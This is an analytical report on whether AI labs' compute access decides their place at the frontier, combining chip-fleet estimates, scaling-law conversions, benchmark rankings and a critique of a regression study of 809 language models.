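# Does access to compute decide which AI labs stay at the frontier?

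## What compute access and the frontier mean

An AI lab's compute access is the computing capacity it can use at a given time, whether it owns the chips or rents them. The frontier consists of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date and the labs that make them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some labs can use several times as many chips as others, and how closely this difference matches the difference in their models' capabilities matters to anyone who wants to start, invest in or regulate a lab. If reaching the frontier requires access to an enormous number of chips, few companies will get there, and a government that tracks the chips will know roughly which companies to watch. If better methods can substitute for chips, more companies may reach the frontier, and tracking chips might not identify them.

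A lab's compute access depends on the chips it can use, whether it owns or rents them. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates how many chips exist and who uses them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, so counting only the chips they own would understate their compute. The same method would overstate Google DeepMind's compute, because its parent company owns an enormous fleet but only part of it goes to the lab.

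Fleets also mix chips of different makes and ages. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total processing speed. Some instead use B300-equivalents, based on a newer and faster Nvidia chip. The same fleet equals fewer B300s than H100s, so figures in the two units are not comparable.

### Training compute

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text comes in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training one released model. A common estimate is:

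training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are for the model's prediction, and about four more are for working out how to adjust the parameter during training. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and only that fraction counts.) A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

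An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run gets perhaps a quarter of that. At this rate, training the example model would take 10,000 chips four weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $13 million, which seems affordable for many companies.

### Research, final runs and serving users

The final training run is a small part of what a lab does with its chips. Before that run, the lab does experiments at various sizes, generates synthetic training data, and trains whole models that it never releases. The compute used for this earlier work is called research compute. After release, the lab needs chips to answer users' requests, which is called inference.

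*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, only about $500 million of it on the final runs of released models. Final runs accounted for 10% of this spending but probably a larger share of the operations performed, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Serving users cost about another $1.8 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. By 2025, OpenAI's compute was divided roughly evenly between serving users and everything else.

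Outsiders can estimate the training compute of a released model more easily than a lab's total compute, but the figure can be a misleading guide to the lab's resources. OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of the earlier and weaker GPT-4.5. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* notes that the company's spending on research and training compute was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. A rival that learns which of other labs' experiments worked can skip many of its own, so the cost of the final run is closer to what it would have to spend to catch up.

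### Why more compute gives better models

A larger model can hold more detailed patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to learn. Both cost compute. A scaling law is a regular relationship between such inputs and a model's performance, and the regularity in this case is that equal steps in capability take equal *multiples* of compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write it as

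C = k · ln F + b

where C is the model's capability, F its training compute and ln the natural logarithm. The number k is the return on extra compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To isolate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute and in little else, so they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each built in several sizes from one recipe. The average came out at k = 0.168, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

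Because of the logarithm, going from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP adds k × ln 2, about 0.12. Going from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁵ adds the same 0.12, though it takes ten times as many extra operations. The frontier itself rose by about 0.55 units a year in the same study, which allows a conversion of compute gaps into time:

| Advantage in training compute | Gain in capability | Equivalent frontier progress |
|---|---|---|
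| 2 times | 0.12 | 2.5 months |
| 5 times | 0.27 | 6 months |
| 10 times | 0.39 | 8.5 months |
| 100 times | 0.77 | 17 months |

By this estimate, a lab with half its rival's training compute is ten or eleven weeks behind. One good idea could close that gap, and an earlier release date could hide it, but a tenfold compute gap is much harder to hide. These estimates are rough because k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the Llama families, which means a tenfold gap could equal a lag of six to ten months. They are also based on a dozen models from one company.

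The compute a lab needs to keep up has also been growing fast. Epoch AI, using models released up to May 2024, found that training compute at the frontier grew 4 to 5 times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November 2026, gives a newer figure of 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020. In a separate breakdown of a slightly slower trend, Epoch AI found that the number of chips per run grew about 1.7 times a year, the length of runs 1.5 times and the speed of the chips 1.4 times. Access matters most directly for the number of chips, which contributed the most growth. A lab that trains next year's model on this year's compute will use a fifth of what the trend requires and lose about half a year, by the table above.

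### Effective compute

The b in the formula is the other way up. Compute efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, and effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = efficiency factor × training compute

Suppose one lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and a rival trains one with 2 × 10²⁵, but the first lab's methods get twice as much out of each operation. With the rival's methods as the baseline, both models have an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the formula predicts that they will be equally capable. The first lab's better methods raise its b by k × ln 2, or 0.12, which is as much as the rival gains by using twice the compute.

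Algorithmic progress reduces the training compute needed for a given capability, although much of it may come from better data. It is fast, but its exact rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 each year, but their results range from no improvement to a factor of 50. Epoch AI's later *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of around 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. If the factor is 6, a lab with a sixth of the leader's compute and fully up-to-date methods could build today what the leader built a year ago. Matching the leader's current model would be harder, since the leader may well have the new methods too.

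Efficiency and chips may not be independent, so a lab short of one may not be able to make up for it with the other. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. These are tiny training runs, and the result may not extend to the frontier. But if the best ideas do help more at larger scale, a lab with few chips gains less from the same idea, and some of the big labs' apparent ingenuity is an effect of their scale.

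Distillation also makes it harder to tell how much compute a model required. It means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher, which may be the lab's own, a competitor's, or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed about 3% of the teacher's compute. A distilled model's compute figure leaves out the teacher's compute, so the model can look very efficient even when most of the compute went into the teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason.

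### Measuring who is at the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a score. Models soon get nearly everything right on any single benchmark, so comparisons over time rely on composites, which combine several benchmarks. Two composites matter here.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

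Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which is how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. A statistical procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of results, using benchmarks that share models to link those that don't. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The only inputs are benchmark scores, so any link between the ECI and a lab's chips comes from the data and isn't built into the method.

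Those two anchor models can also be used to convert the scaling law roughly into ECI points. They are 0.84 units apart in the scores of Ho and colleagues and 20 points apart on the ECI, so a doubling of training compute corresponds to about 3 ECI points and a tenfold increase to about 9. The uncertainty in a single score can be larger than the gain from a doubling. In Epoch AI's data for December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with a score of 154 (range 151.5 to 158.4), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 (range 149 to 157).

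The Intelligence Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a simpler measure, a weighted average of test results. Version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Scores from different versions are not comparable because Artificial Analysis changes both the weights and the tests. Coding made up 20% of version 4.3, according to the newsletter The Code, and makes up 25% now. On 4 September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test on which the best models had little room left to improve and added harder office tasks.

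The choice of tests can change a model's ranking, and with it which lab is in first place. An early brief, OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, reported "similar performance" on the Artificial Analysis index for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) showed Astra 6 points ahead of Sol and level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The index by then included a harder version of the coding test Terminal-Bench, on which Astra scored 59% and Sol 40%. That same month, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* showed Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable 5.1 ahead by 167 to 164 when only software engineering counted.

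Labs specialise in different skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall capability and worse on one that used images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. A two-point gap between leading labs may therefore reflect what each lab chose to work on, and be only weak evidence about its chips.

### Three claims about compute

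"Compute decides who wins" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

- **Compute is necessary.** No lab reaches the frontier without compute on something like the leaders' scale. A lab that got there with a small fraction of it would be a counterexample, though a weaker one if it had distilled a leader's model.
- **Compute is sufficient.** A lab with as much compute as the leaders will reach the frontier. A lab with plenty of chips and mediocre models counts against this.
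- **Compute fixes the order.** Among labs already at the frontier, the one with more compute has the better model.

The scaling law gives some support to the claim that compute is necessary to stay at the frontier, at least for gaps in compute of ten times or more. It gives much less support to the claim that compute decides the order of the leading labs. They can be within a factor of two or three of one another, and a moderate difference in efficiency is then enough to reverse the ranking. Under the formula, compute is not sufficient either, because a lab with enough chips catches up only if its b is also comparable, and it cannot rent b from a cloud company.

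Timing matters when testing whether compute keeps labs at the frontier, because good models also help labs get more compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic moved to secure more compute in response to fast-growing demand for its models. A lab's chips today may be the result of last year's model, so it is more useful to compare that model with the compute the lab had while building it.

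## Compute held by each lab beside the rank of its models

Labs spent much of 2026 building the models they released that autumn, so the chips they had at the end of 2025 are a reasonable measure of the compute available for that work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) has the best public estimates for that date. It covers the five developers that probably have the most compute: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI describes the estimates as more tentative than its usual data, and some are much more certain than others.

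### Chips at the end of 2025

OpenAI's figure is the best supported because the company has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this capacity into chips using the power needs of Nvidia's main products and assumptions about which chip generations OpenAI was renting. It estimated about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 400,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. Compute grew faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. Each H100-equivalent took about 2 kilowatts of capacity in 2023 and about 1.1 in 2025.

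OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud compute in 2025, which provides a rough check on estimates of its fleet. If the fleet grew steadily from 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents that year, it averaged 1.05 million, and OpenAI paid about $1.74 per H100-equivalent per hour, which is a believable price.

The estimate could still be much too high or too low. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was reporting only the power for its computing equipment. If OpenAI meant the power for whole facilities, including cooling, the fleet could be up to 30% smaller, or about 1.2 million. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on chips that OpenAI's figures presumably leave out. Counting those would add about 25%, and at most 50%.

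Estimates of Anthropic's compute differ depending on the evidence used. OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in an internal memo, which at OpenAI's power use per chip would mean about 1.25 million H100-equivalents. That may be too high, because Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's newest, and the memo is a competitor's guess. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's, which at equal prices would mean only about 700,000 H100-equivalents. That may be too low, because Trainium2 chips are relatively cheap and Anthropic may have done much of its spending late in the year. A single Amazon campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, which rented many more elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates the total at 1 million or more.

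xAI is easier because most of its chips are in two data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, which together had about 550,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller sites probably brought the total to between 600,000 and 700,000.

It is hard to work out how much of Google's and Meta's compute goes to their AI labs. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 4 million were installed and running. About half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as recommendation systems. Some of the cloud half also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and Epoch AI counts that as DeepMind's. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total. Of the 4 million running, that would be a little under 2 million, and Epoch AI is unsure whether that is more than OpenAI had.

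Meta owned about 2.3 million chips. Outside estimates from mid-2025 assigned half of them to frontier AI and half to the systems that choose ads and posts. That would give Meta's AI lab about 1.15 million, or less after subtracting chips that were not yet running. The lab may have had more late in the year, when Meta shifted towards frontier AI and began renting extra capacity. About 1 million is a reasonable central estimate, but it could easily be wrong by a third.

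### Chips at the end of 2026

A December 2026 report by Pilz and Khan for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives estimates for a year later and includes Chinese labs. It puts OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.8 million B300-equivalents each. A B300 has roughly the computing power of two and a half H100s, so OpenAI's fleet more than doubled during the year from 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Seed, the AI lab of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, has about 350,000 B300-equivalents, and DeepSeek has about 35,000.

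Pilz and Khan estimate that the top five US developers have about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese ones, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18. The size of this gap matters to their case for tighter export controls on chips. Parrack (2026) uses a similar number for a different policy aim, arguing in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has enough of a lead to slow frontier development because it has about nine times China's AI compute. That ratio compares whole countries, so it only loosely supports a ratio between developers.

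Smuggling makes the Chinese totals especially uncertain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is more than the OpenAI memo attributed to all of Anthropic at the end of 2025. Any estimate that missed a large part of these chips would understate Chinese labs' compute.

Even the low end of the interval is a big gap. If training compute differed by the same ratio as total compute, and methods were equally good, the Chinese labs would be about six and a half months behind at a ratio of 6 and ten and a half months behind at a ratio of 18, according to the scaling law.

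### The model ranking in late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 58, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese startup Moonshot scored 46, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32.

Three weeks later, all three leading labs had higher scores. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, 5 points above its predecessor, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than both, at 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Google gained 10 points but remained third.

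Meta and xAI are harder to rank. In October the top five models all came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Gemini 4 Argon was next, so neither Meta nor xAI can have scored above 50. Meta's low-cost Muse Ember scored 36 in November. Its Muse Wonder Full had the best result of any model on one of the index's nine tests, and in September its Muse Spark 1.3 was about level with GPT-6 Astra on a separate coding index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). xAI's last clear result was in August, on an older version of the main index. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, level with OpenAI's best model and behind only Anthropic's. These results suggest ranking xAI fourth and Meta fifth, but the order could be the reverse.

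| Lab | Compute, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Compute, end of 2026 (B300-equivalents) | Best score, Index v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | a little under 2 million | – | 60 |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.8 million | 62 |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 1.8 million | 65 |
| Meta | about 1 million | – | 50 or below (October) |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | – | 50 or below (October) |
| ByteDance Seed | – | 350,000 | – |
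| DeepSeek | – | 35,000 | 32 (October) |
| Moonshot | – | – | 46 (October) |

Dashes mark missing figures.

The scores also depend on how much compute a model uses to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. Claude Fable 5.2 produced 275 million tokens during the tests, while the median for comparable models was about 73 million. Some of Anthropic's 3-point lead may therefore come from letting the model work for longer, and a lab can gain that kind of lead by using more chips after training is over.

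A tenfold gap in compute can appear as near-parity or a clear lag between American and Chinese models, depending on which tests the index includes. On version 5 of the index, the best Chinese model was 12 points behind the leader. On the previous version, the best open-weight model was only 3 points behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the top score on one coding test, but it scored 34% on a new test of scientific work, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

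### A rank correlation by hand

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. For each lab, take the difference d between its rank in compute and its rank in model quality. With n labs, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they have no overall relationship.

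Only the labs' order by compute matters here, so DeepSeek can be listed with the American labs even though the estimate of its compute is in a different unit and from a year later. Its 35,000 B300-equivalents equal fewer than 100,000 H100s, far less than xAI had a year earlier.

| Lab | Compute rank | Model rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
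| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 10. For all six labs, ρ = 1 − 60/210, or 0.71, which is a fairly strong correlation. DeepSeek is last on both lists, so removing it leaves the sum at 10 but reduces n to 5, and ρ falls to 1 − 60/120, or 0.5, which is moderate.

Moonshot's compute is not in the table, but the ten-to-one ratio suggests that Moonshot has less than any of the five American labs. Adding Moonshot gives a ρ between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on whether it has more chips than DeepSeek and whether its model is better than Meta's and xAI's.

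Among the three labs with the best models, the relationship is reversed. Google had the most compute and the third-best model, while Anthropic had the least compute and the best model. The rank correlation is 1 − 48/24, or −1, the lowest possible value. This is weak evidence, because three labs can be ranked in only six orders, and chance alone would produce this one a sixth of the time.

Five or six labs is also a small sample. If compute were unrelated to model quality, a ρ of 0.5 or more would still occur by chance 22.5% of the time with five labs (27 of the 120 possible orders). With six labs, a ρ of 0.71 or more would occur about 7% of the time. To meet the usual 5% standard, five labs would need a ρ of at least 0.9.

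### How far the errors could reorder the labs

These calculations treat the ranks as known, but several are very uncertain. Google DeepMind and OpenAI could be in the opposite order on compute, and so could Anthropic and Meta. Meta and xAI could be in the opposite order on model quality, and so could Anthropic and OpenAI, whose order depends on the index used. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September came with a record score on the maths version of that index.

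These four swaps allow 16 combinations. For the five American labs, ρ ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. It is 0.1 if Meta is given more compute than Anthropic and nothing else in the table changes. Making only the other three swaps raises it to 0.9, with Google and Anthropic each one place away from their model rank in the compute ranking. With DeepSeek included, the range is about 0.5 to 0.9. For the top three labs alone, it is −1 to 0.5, so the correlation could be negative or positive.

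The timing of model releases affects ρ as much as the measurement errors do. In August, when Grok 4.6 had just come out, xAI's best model ranked level with OpenAI's and ahead of Google's and Meta's. If the labs were ranked in the same order by compute, ρ for the American labs would have been at most 0.1 then. xAI had less than half as many chips as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but its model matched OpenAI's best for at least a few weeks.

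The date of the compute estimate is also a problem. Anthropic had perhaps 60% or 70% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 and about the same amount as OpenAI a year later, so it must have added chips very quickly. In the spring of 2026 it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic may have used some of its new chips to train Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. If so, its first place owes less to using chips efficiently than the table suggests.

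The gap between DeepSeek and the three leaders remains despite all the reshuffling. DeepSeek's score was about half of theirs, and at the end of 2026 it had about a fiftieth of the compute of OpenAI or Anthropic. No plausible error in either estimate would close that gap. This fits the claim that a lab needs a lot of compute to reach the frontier, but a single Chinese lab with weaker models is little evidence for it. Meta is evidence against the claim that compute is sufficient, because it had roughly as many chips as Anthropic but its models scored at least 8 points lower in October.

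The evidence is weakest for the claim that compute determines how the leading labs rank. Even perfect figures for half a dozen labs would not be enough to test this, because the labs also differ in staff, data and methods. A regression on hundreds of models, using each model's training compute, can separate some of these effects.

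## A study of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) ran a regression of this kind in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They asked how much of the difference between language models comes from training compute and how much from methods that a developer keeps to itself, the "secret sauce". *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from their own institute, MIT FutureTech, reports that scale alone explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. But that figure mostly describes how the frontier moved over two years, and it depends heavily on a guess about one model. In the same data, compute plays a much smaller role among labs competing at the same time.

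### The data and the regression

The 809 models came out between late 2022 and March 2025. Most are open-weight models from a leaderboard that the model-hosting company Hugging Face ran until March 2025. Mertens and colleagues added closed models from other sources, collected token counts by hand from developers' papers and web pages, and calculated training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. They estimated separate effects for ten major developers, which made 122 of the models.

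Many of the 809 models are variants of the same base models. On the leaderboard, 770 models come from 211 base models, and each variant gets its base model's token count. The regression therefore has less independent information about compute than 809 unrelated models would provide.

The measure of performance is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, adjusted so that pure guessing scores zero. Mertens and colleagues converted each score y to log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), because a percentage flattens out as it nears 100. A score of 50% is 0 log-odds, 69% is 0.8 and 90% is 2.2. They then fitted this equation:

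log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

It has the same form as the scaling law C = k · ln F + b, with b split into parts. The period effect represents progress that all developers share, the developer effect represents a company's own advantage, and the model effect is whatever remains.

The coefficient of 0.789 means that ten times the training compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%. Because the regression includes a separate effect for each major developer, the coefficient depends largely on comparisons between bigger and smaller models from the same company.

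### Turning an effect into a compute factor

A developer effect in log-odds is hard to interpret, so Mertens and colleagues converted it into the multiple of training compute that would do as much good:

M = 10^(effect / compute coefficient)

DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 means that it got as much from its compute as a typical small developer would have got from about 2.3 times as much, since 10^(0.282/0.789) ≈ 2.3. By the same calculation, the factor for Microsoft, whose effect is 1.407, is about 60.

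| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Compute factor, relative to small developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | about 60 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | about 60 |
| 01-AI | 1.071 (0.159) | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 (0.198) | 7 |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6 |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 5 |
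| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3 |

To cancel a tenfold disadvantage in training compute, a developer's effect must exceed its rival's by 0.789, the value of the coefficient. A hundredfold disadvantage takes twice that, or 1.578. Microsoft's effect exceeds DeepSeek's by 1.125, enough to cancel a disadvantage of about 27-fold. OpenAI's exceeds Anthropic's by only 0.065, enough to cancel a 1.2-fold disadvantage.

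The estimates are least certain for the labs most relevant to this question. OpenAI's standard error is nearly as large as its estimated effect, and a 95% interval for its compute factor runs from about a fifth to more than 500. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are similarly uncertain. All three labs have mostly large models in the data, so an error in the compute coefficient would shift their effects together. Comparisons among the three may therefore be more reliable than comparisons with small developers, but these estimates can't show that any of the three was more efficient than an ordinary small developer.

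Distillation probably explains part of the high factors for Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had generated, and Nvidia made its Minitron models by cutting down a larger model and training what was left on the larger model's outputs. The compute figures for these small models leave out the compute used for the larger models.

### How much each factor explains

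Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to divide the variation in scores among compute, period and developer. This method adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Compute explains about 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% among the 122 models from major developers. Developer effects explain 14 to 18% in these two samples, and up to 34% when the major developers' models are split into larger and smaller halves.

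Shared progress explains only 3 to 10% of the differences between models, but it was fast. Its effect of 0.692 between the earliest and latest periods is equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, which implies a factor of roughly 3.5 a year, lower than the factor of 6 that Ho and colleagues estimated. Some of what they count as algorithmic progress is probably included in the developer and model effects here. Oddly, the whole gain had appeared by the middle period, which ended in June 2024.

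Individual models account for 47% of the variation. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile, after the regression adjusted for who made it and when. This suggests that even a very good lab can't reliably repeat its best result. But the model effect also includes any errors in the compute figures, and a model built for coding may do badly on an academic test without being inefficient. The 41-fold range is therefore probably wider than the real differences in how well a lab trained its models.

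The gains from better methods are clearest below the frontier. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% in early 2023 after about 10²³·¹ FLOP of training. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with about 10²¹·⁴ FLOP. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to this 50-fold reduction. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was 8,000-fold.

These reductions overstate how little compute a developer would need to train a model from scratch. Minitron's figure covers only the training on about 100 billion tokens after Nvidia cut it down from the larger model. An 8,000-fold reduction would leave about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could supply in under a day. A model listed as reaching this score with so little compute almost certainly got its abilities from another model or has the wrong compute figure.

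### The 80 to 90% headline

For their main result, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in the earliest period of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the latest, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Scaling accounted for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. They concluded that frontier performance was becoming even more dependent on compute.

The score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, an increase of about 2.5 log-odds. Scaling compute contributed an estimated 2.9, more than the whole increase. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI and Meta added 0.3. The change in the model effect subtracted 1.3. By the published coefficients, Llama 2 scored about 0.9 log-odds above the regression's prediction for it, and GPT-4.5 scored about 0.5 below.

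A comparison of two models released 19 months apart shows how the frontier advanced, but not why one lab was ahead of another at either date. If every lab had increased its training compute a hundredfold in those months and their order depended entirely on talent, scaling would still explain most of the improvement in the best model.

Llama 2 is also a poor stand-in for the frontier of 2023. Four months before its release, OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model that Epoch AI estimates used about 26 times as much training compute. Starting with Llama 2 greatly overstates how much the frontier's compute grew.

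The 80% and 90% shares credited to compute depend on where the count begins, because log-odds have no natural zero. Both shares are consistent with the published coefficients if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the compute used to train Llama 2. From there, scaling compute accounts for 4.7 of Llama 2's 6.1 log-odds and 7.6 of GPT-4.5's 8.6. Starting from 10²² FLOP would lower the shares to 52% and 81%, though compute would still be the largest factor.

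### The guess about GPT-4.5

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 5,000 times Llama 2's compute. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about one-sixtieth as much. Epoch labels its estimate low-precision because it is based on benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, far less than the 60-fold gap between the two estimates.

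GPT-4.5's training compute can also be estimated from hardware, without using benchmarks. In its breakdown of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at a quarter of their maximum speed, they supplied between 8 × 10²⁵ and 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even 100,000 H100s running at full speed for all 165 days would have supplied only about a third of the figure that Mertens and colleagues used. Their figure is also about eight times the compute of Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knows of.

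The headline changes a lot with a more plausible figure. The table below keeps the published coefficients and changes only GPT-4.5's compute.

| GPT-4.5's training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Scaling's share of GPT-4.5's performance | Scaling's share of the gain since Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ | Mertens and colleagues | 88% | 115% |
| 3.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, high end | 79% | 82% |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | Hardware, low end | 73% | 62% |
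| 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | 72% | 59% |

Scaling remains the largest contributor in every row. But the rise from 77% to 88% shrinks to at most two percentage points, and becomes a fall with the two lower figures. GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency also disappears with the lowest figure, where its model effect is about the same as Llama 2's.

Comparing with GPT-4 instead of Llama 2 would give an even smaller increase in compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that GPT-4.5 used between 3 and 17 times as much training compute as GPT-4, far less than 5,000 times.

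### Where the closed models' figures come from

The guesses for large closed models come from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that supplied parameter and token counts for 49 models. Its author, Alan D. Thompson (2026), is not the Neil Thompson who co-wrote the study. He bases his estimates on prices, benchmark results, chip supply, comparisons with open models, and private information from labs. He says an estimate of 2 trillion parameters means roughly 1 to 3 trillion. Some of his estimates have held up well. For example, he put Grok-3 at 3 trillion parameters months before xAI's chief executive gave the same number.

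A model's compute is harder to estimate than its size, because it also depends on the number of training tokens. Alan Thompson begins his token estimates with a ratio of tokens to parameters, then adjusts them using other evidence. Without the adjustment, overestimating a model's size by a factor of two would also double its token estimate, making the compute estimate four times too high.

The regression is partly circular because MMLU-Pro is among the benchmarks he uses to judge a model's size. A high score can lead to a high estimate of compute, and models with more compute then have higher scores in the regression. This would make compute look more important than it is.

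Multiplying *total* parameters by tokens also overstates the compute of any model that uses only some of its parameters on each token. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* describes GPT-4 as having over 1 trillion total parameters and about 200 billion active ones, so using the total would overstate GPT-4's compute about fivefold.

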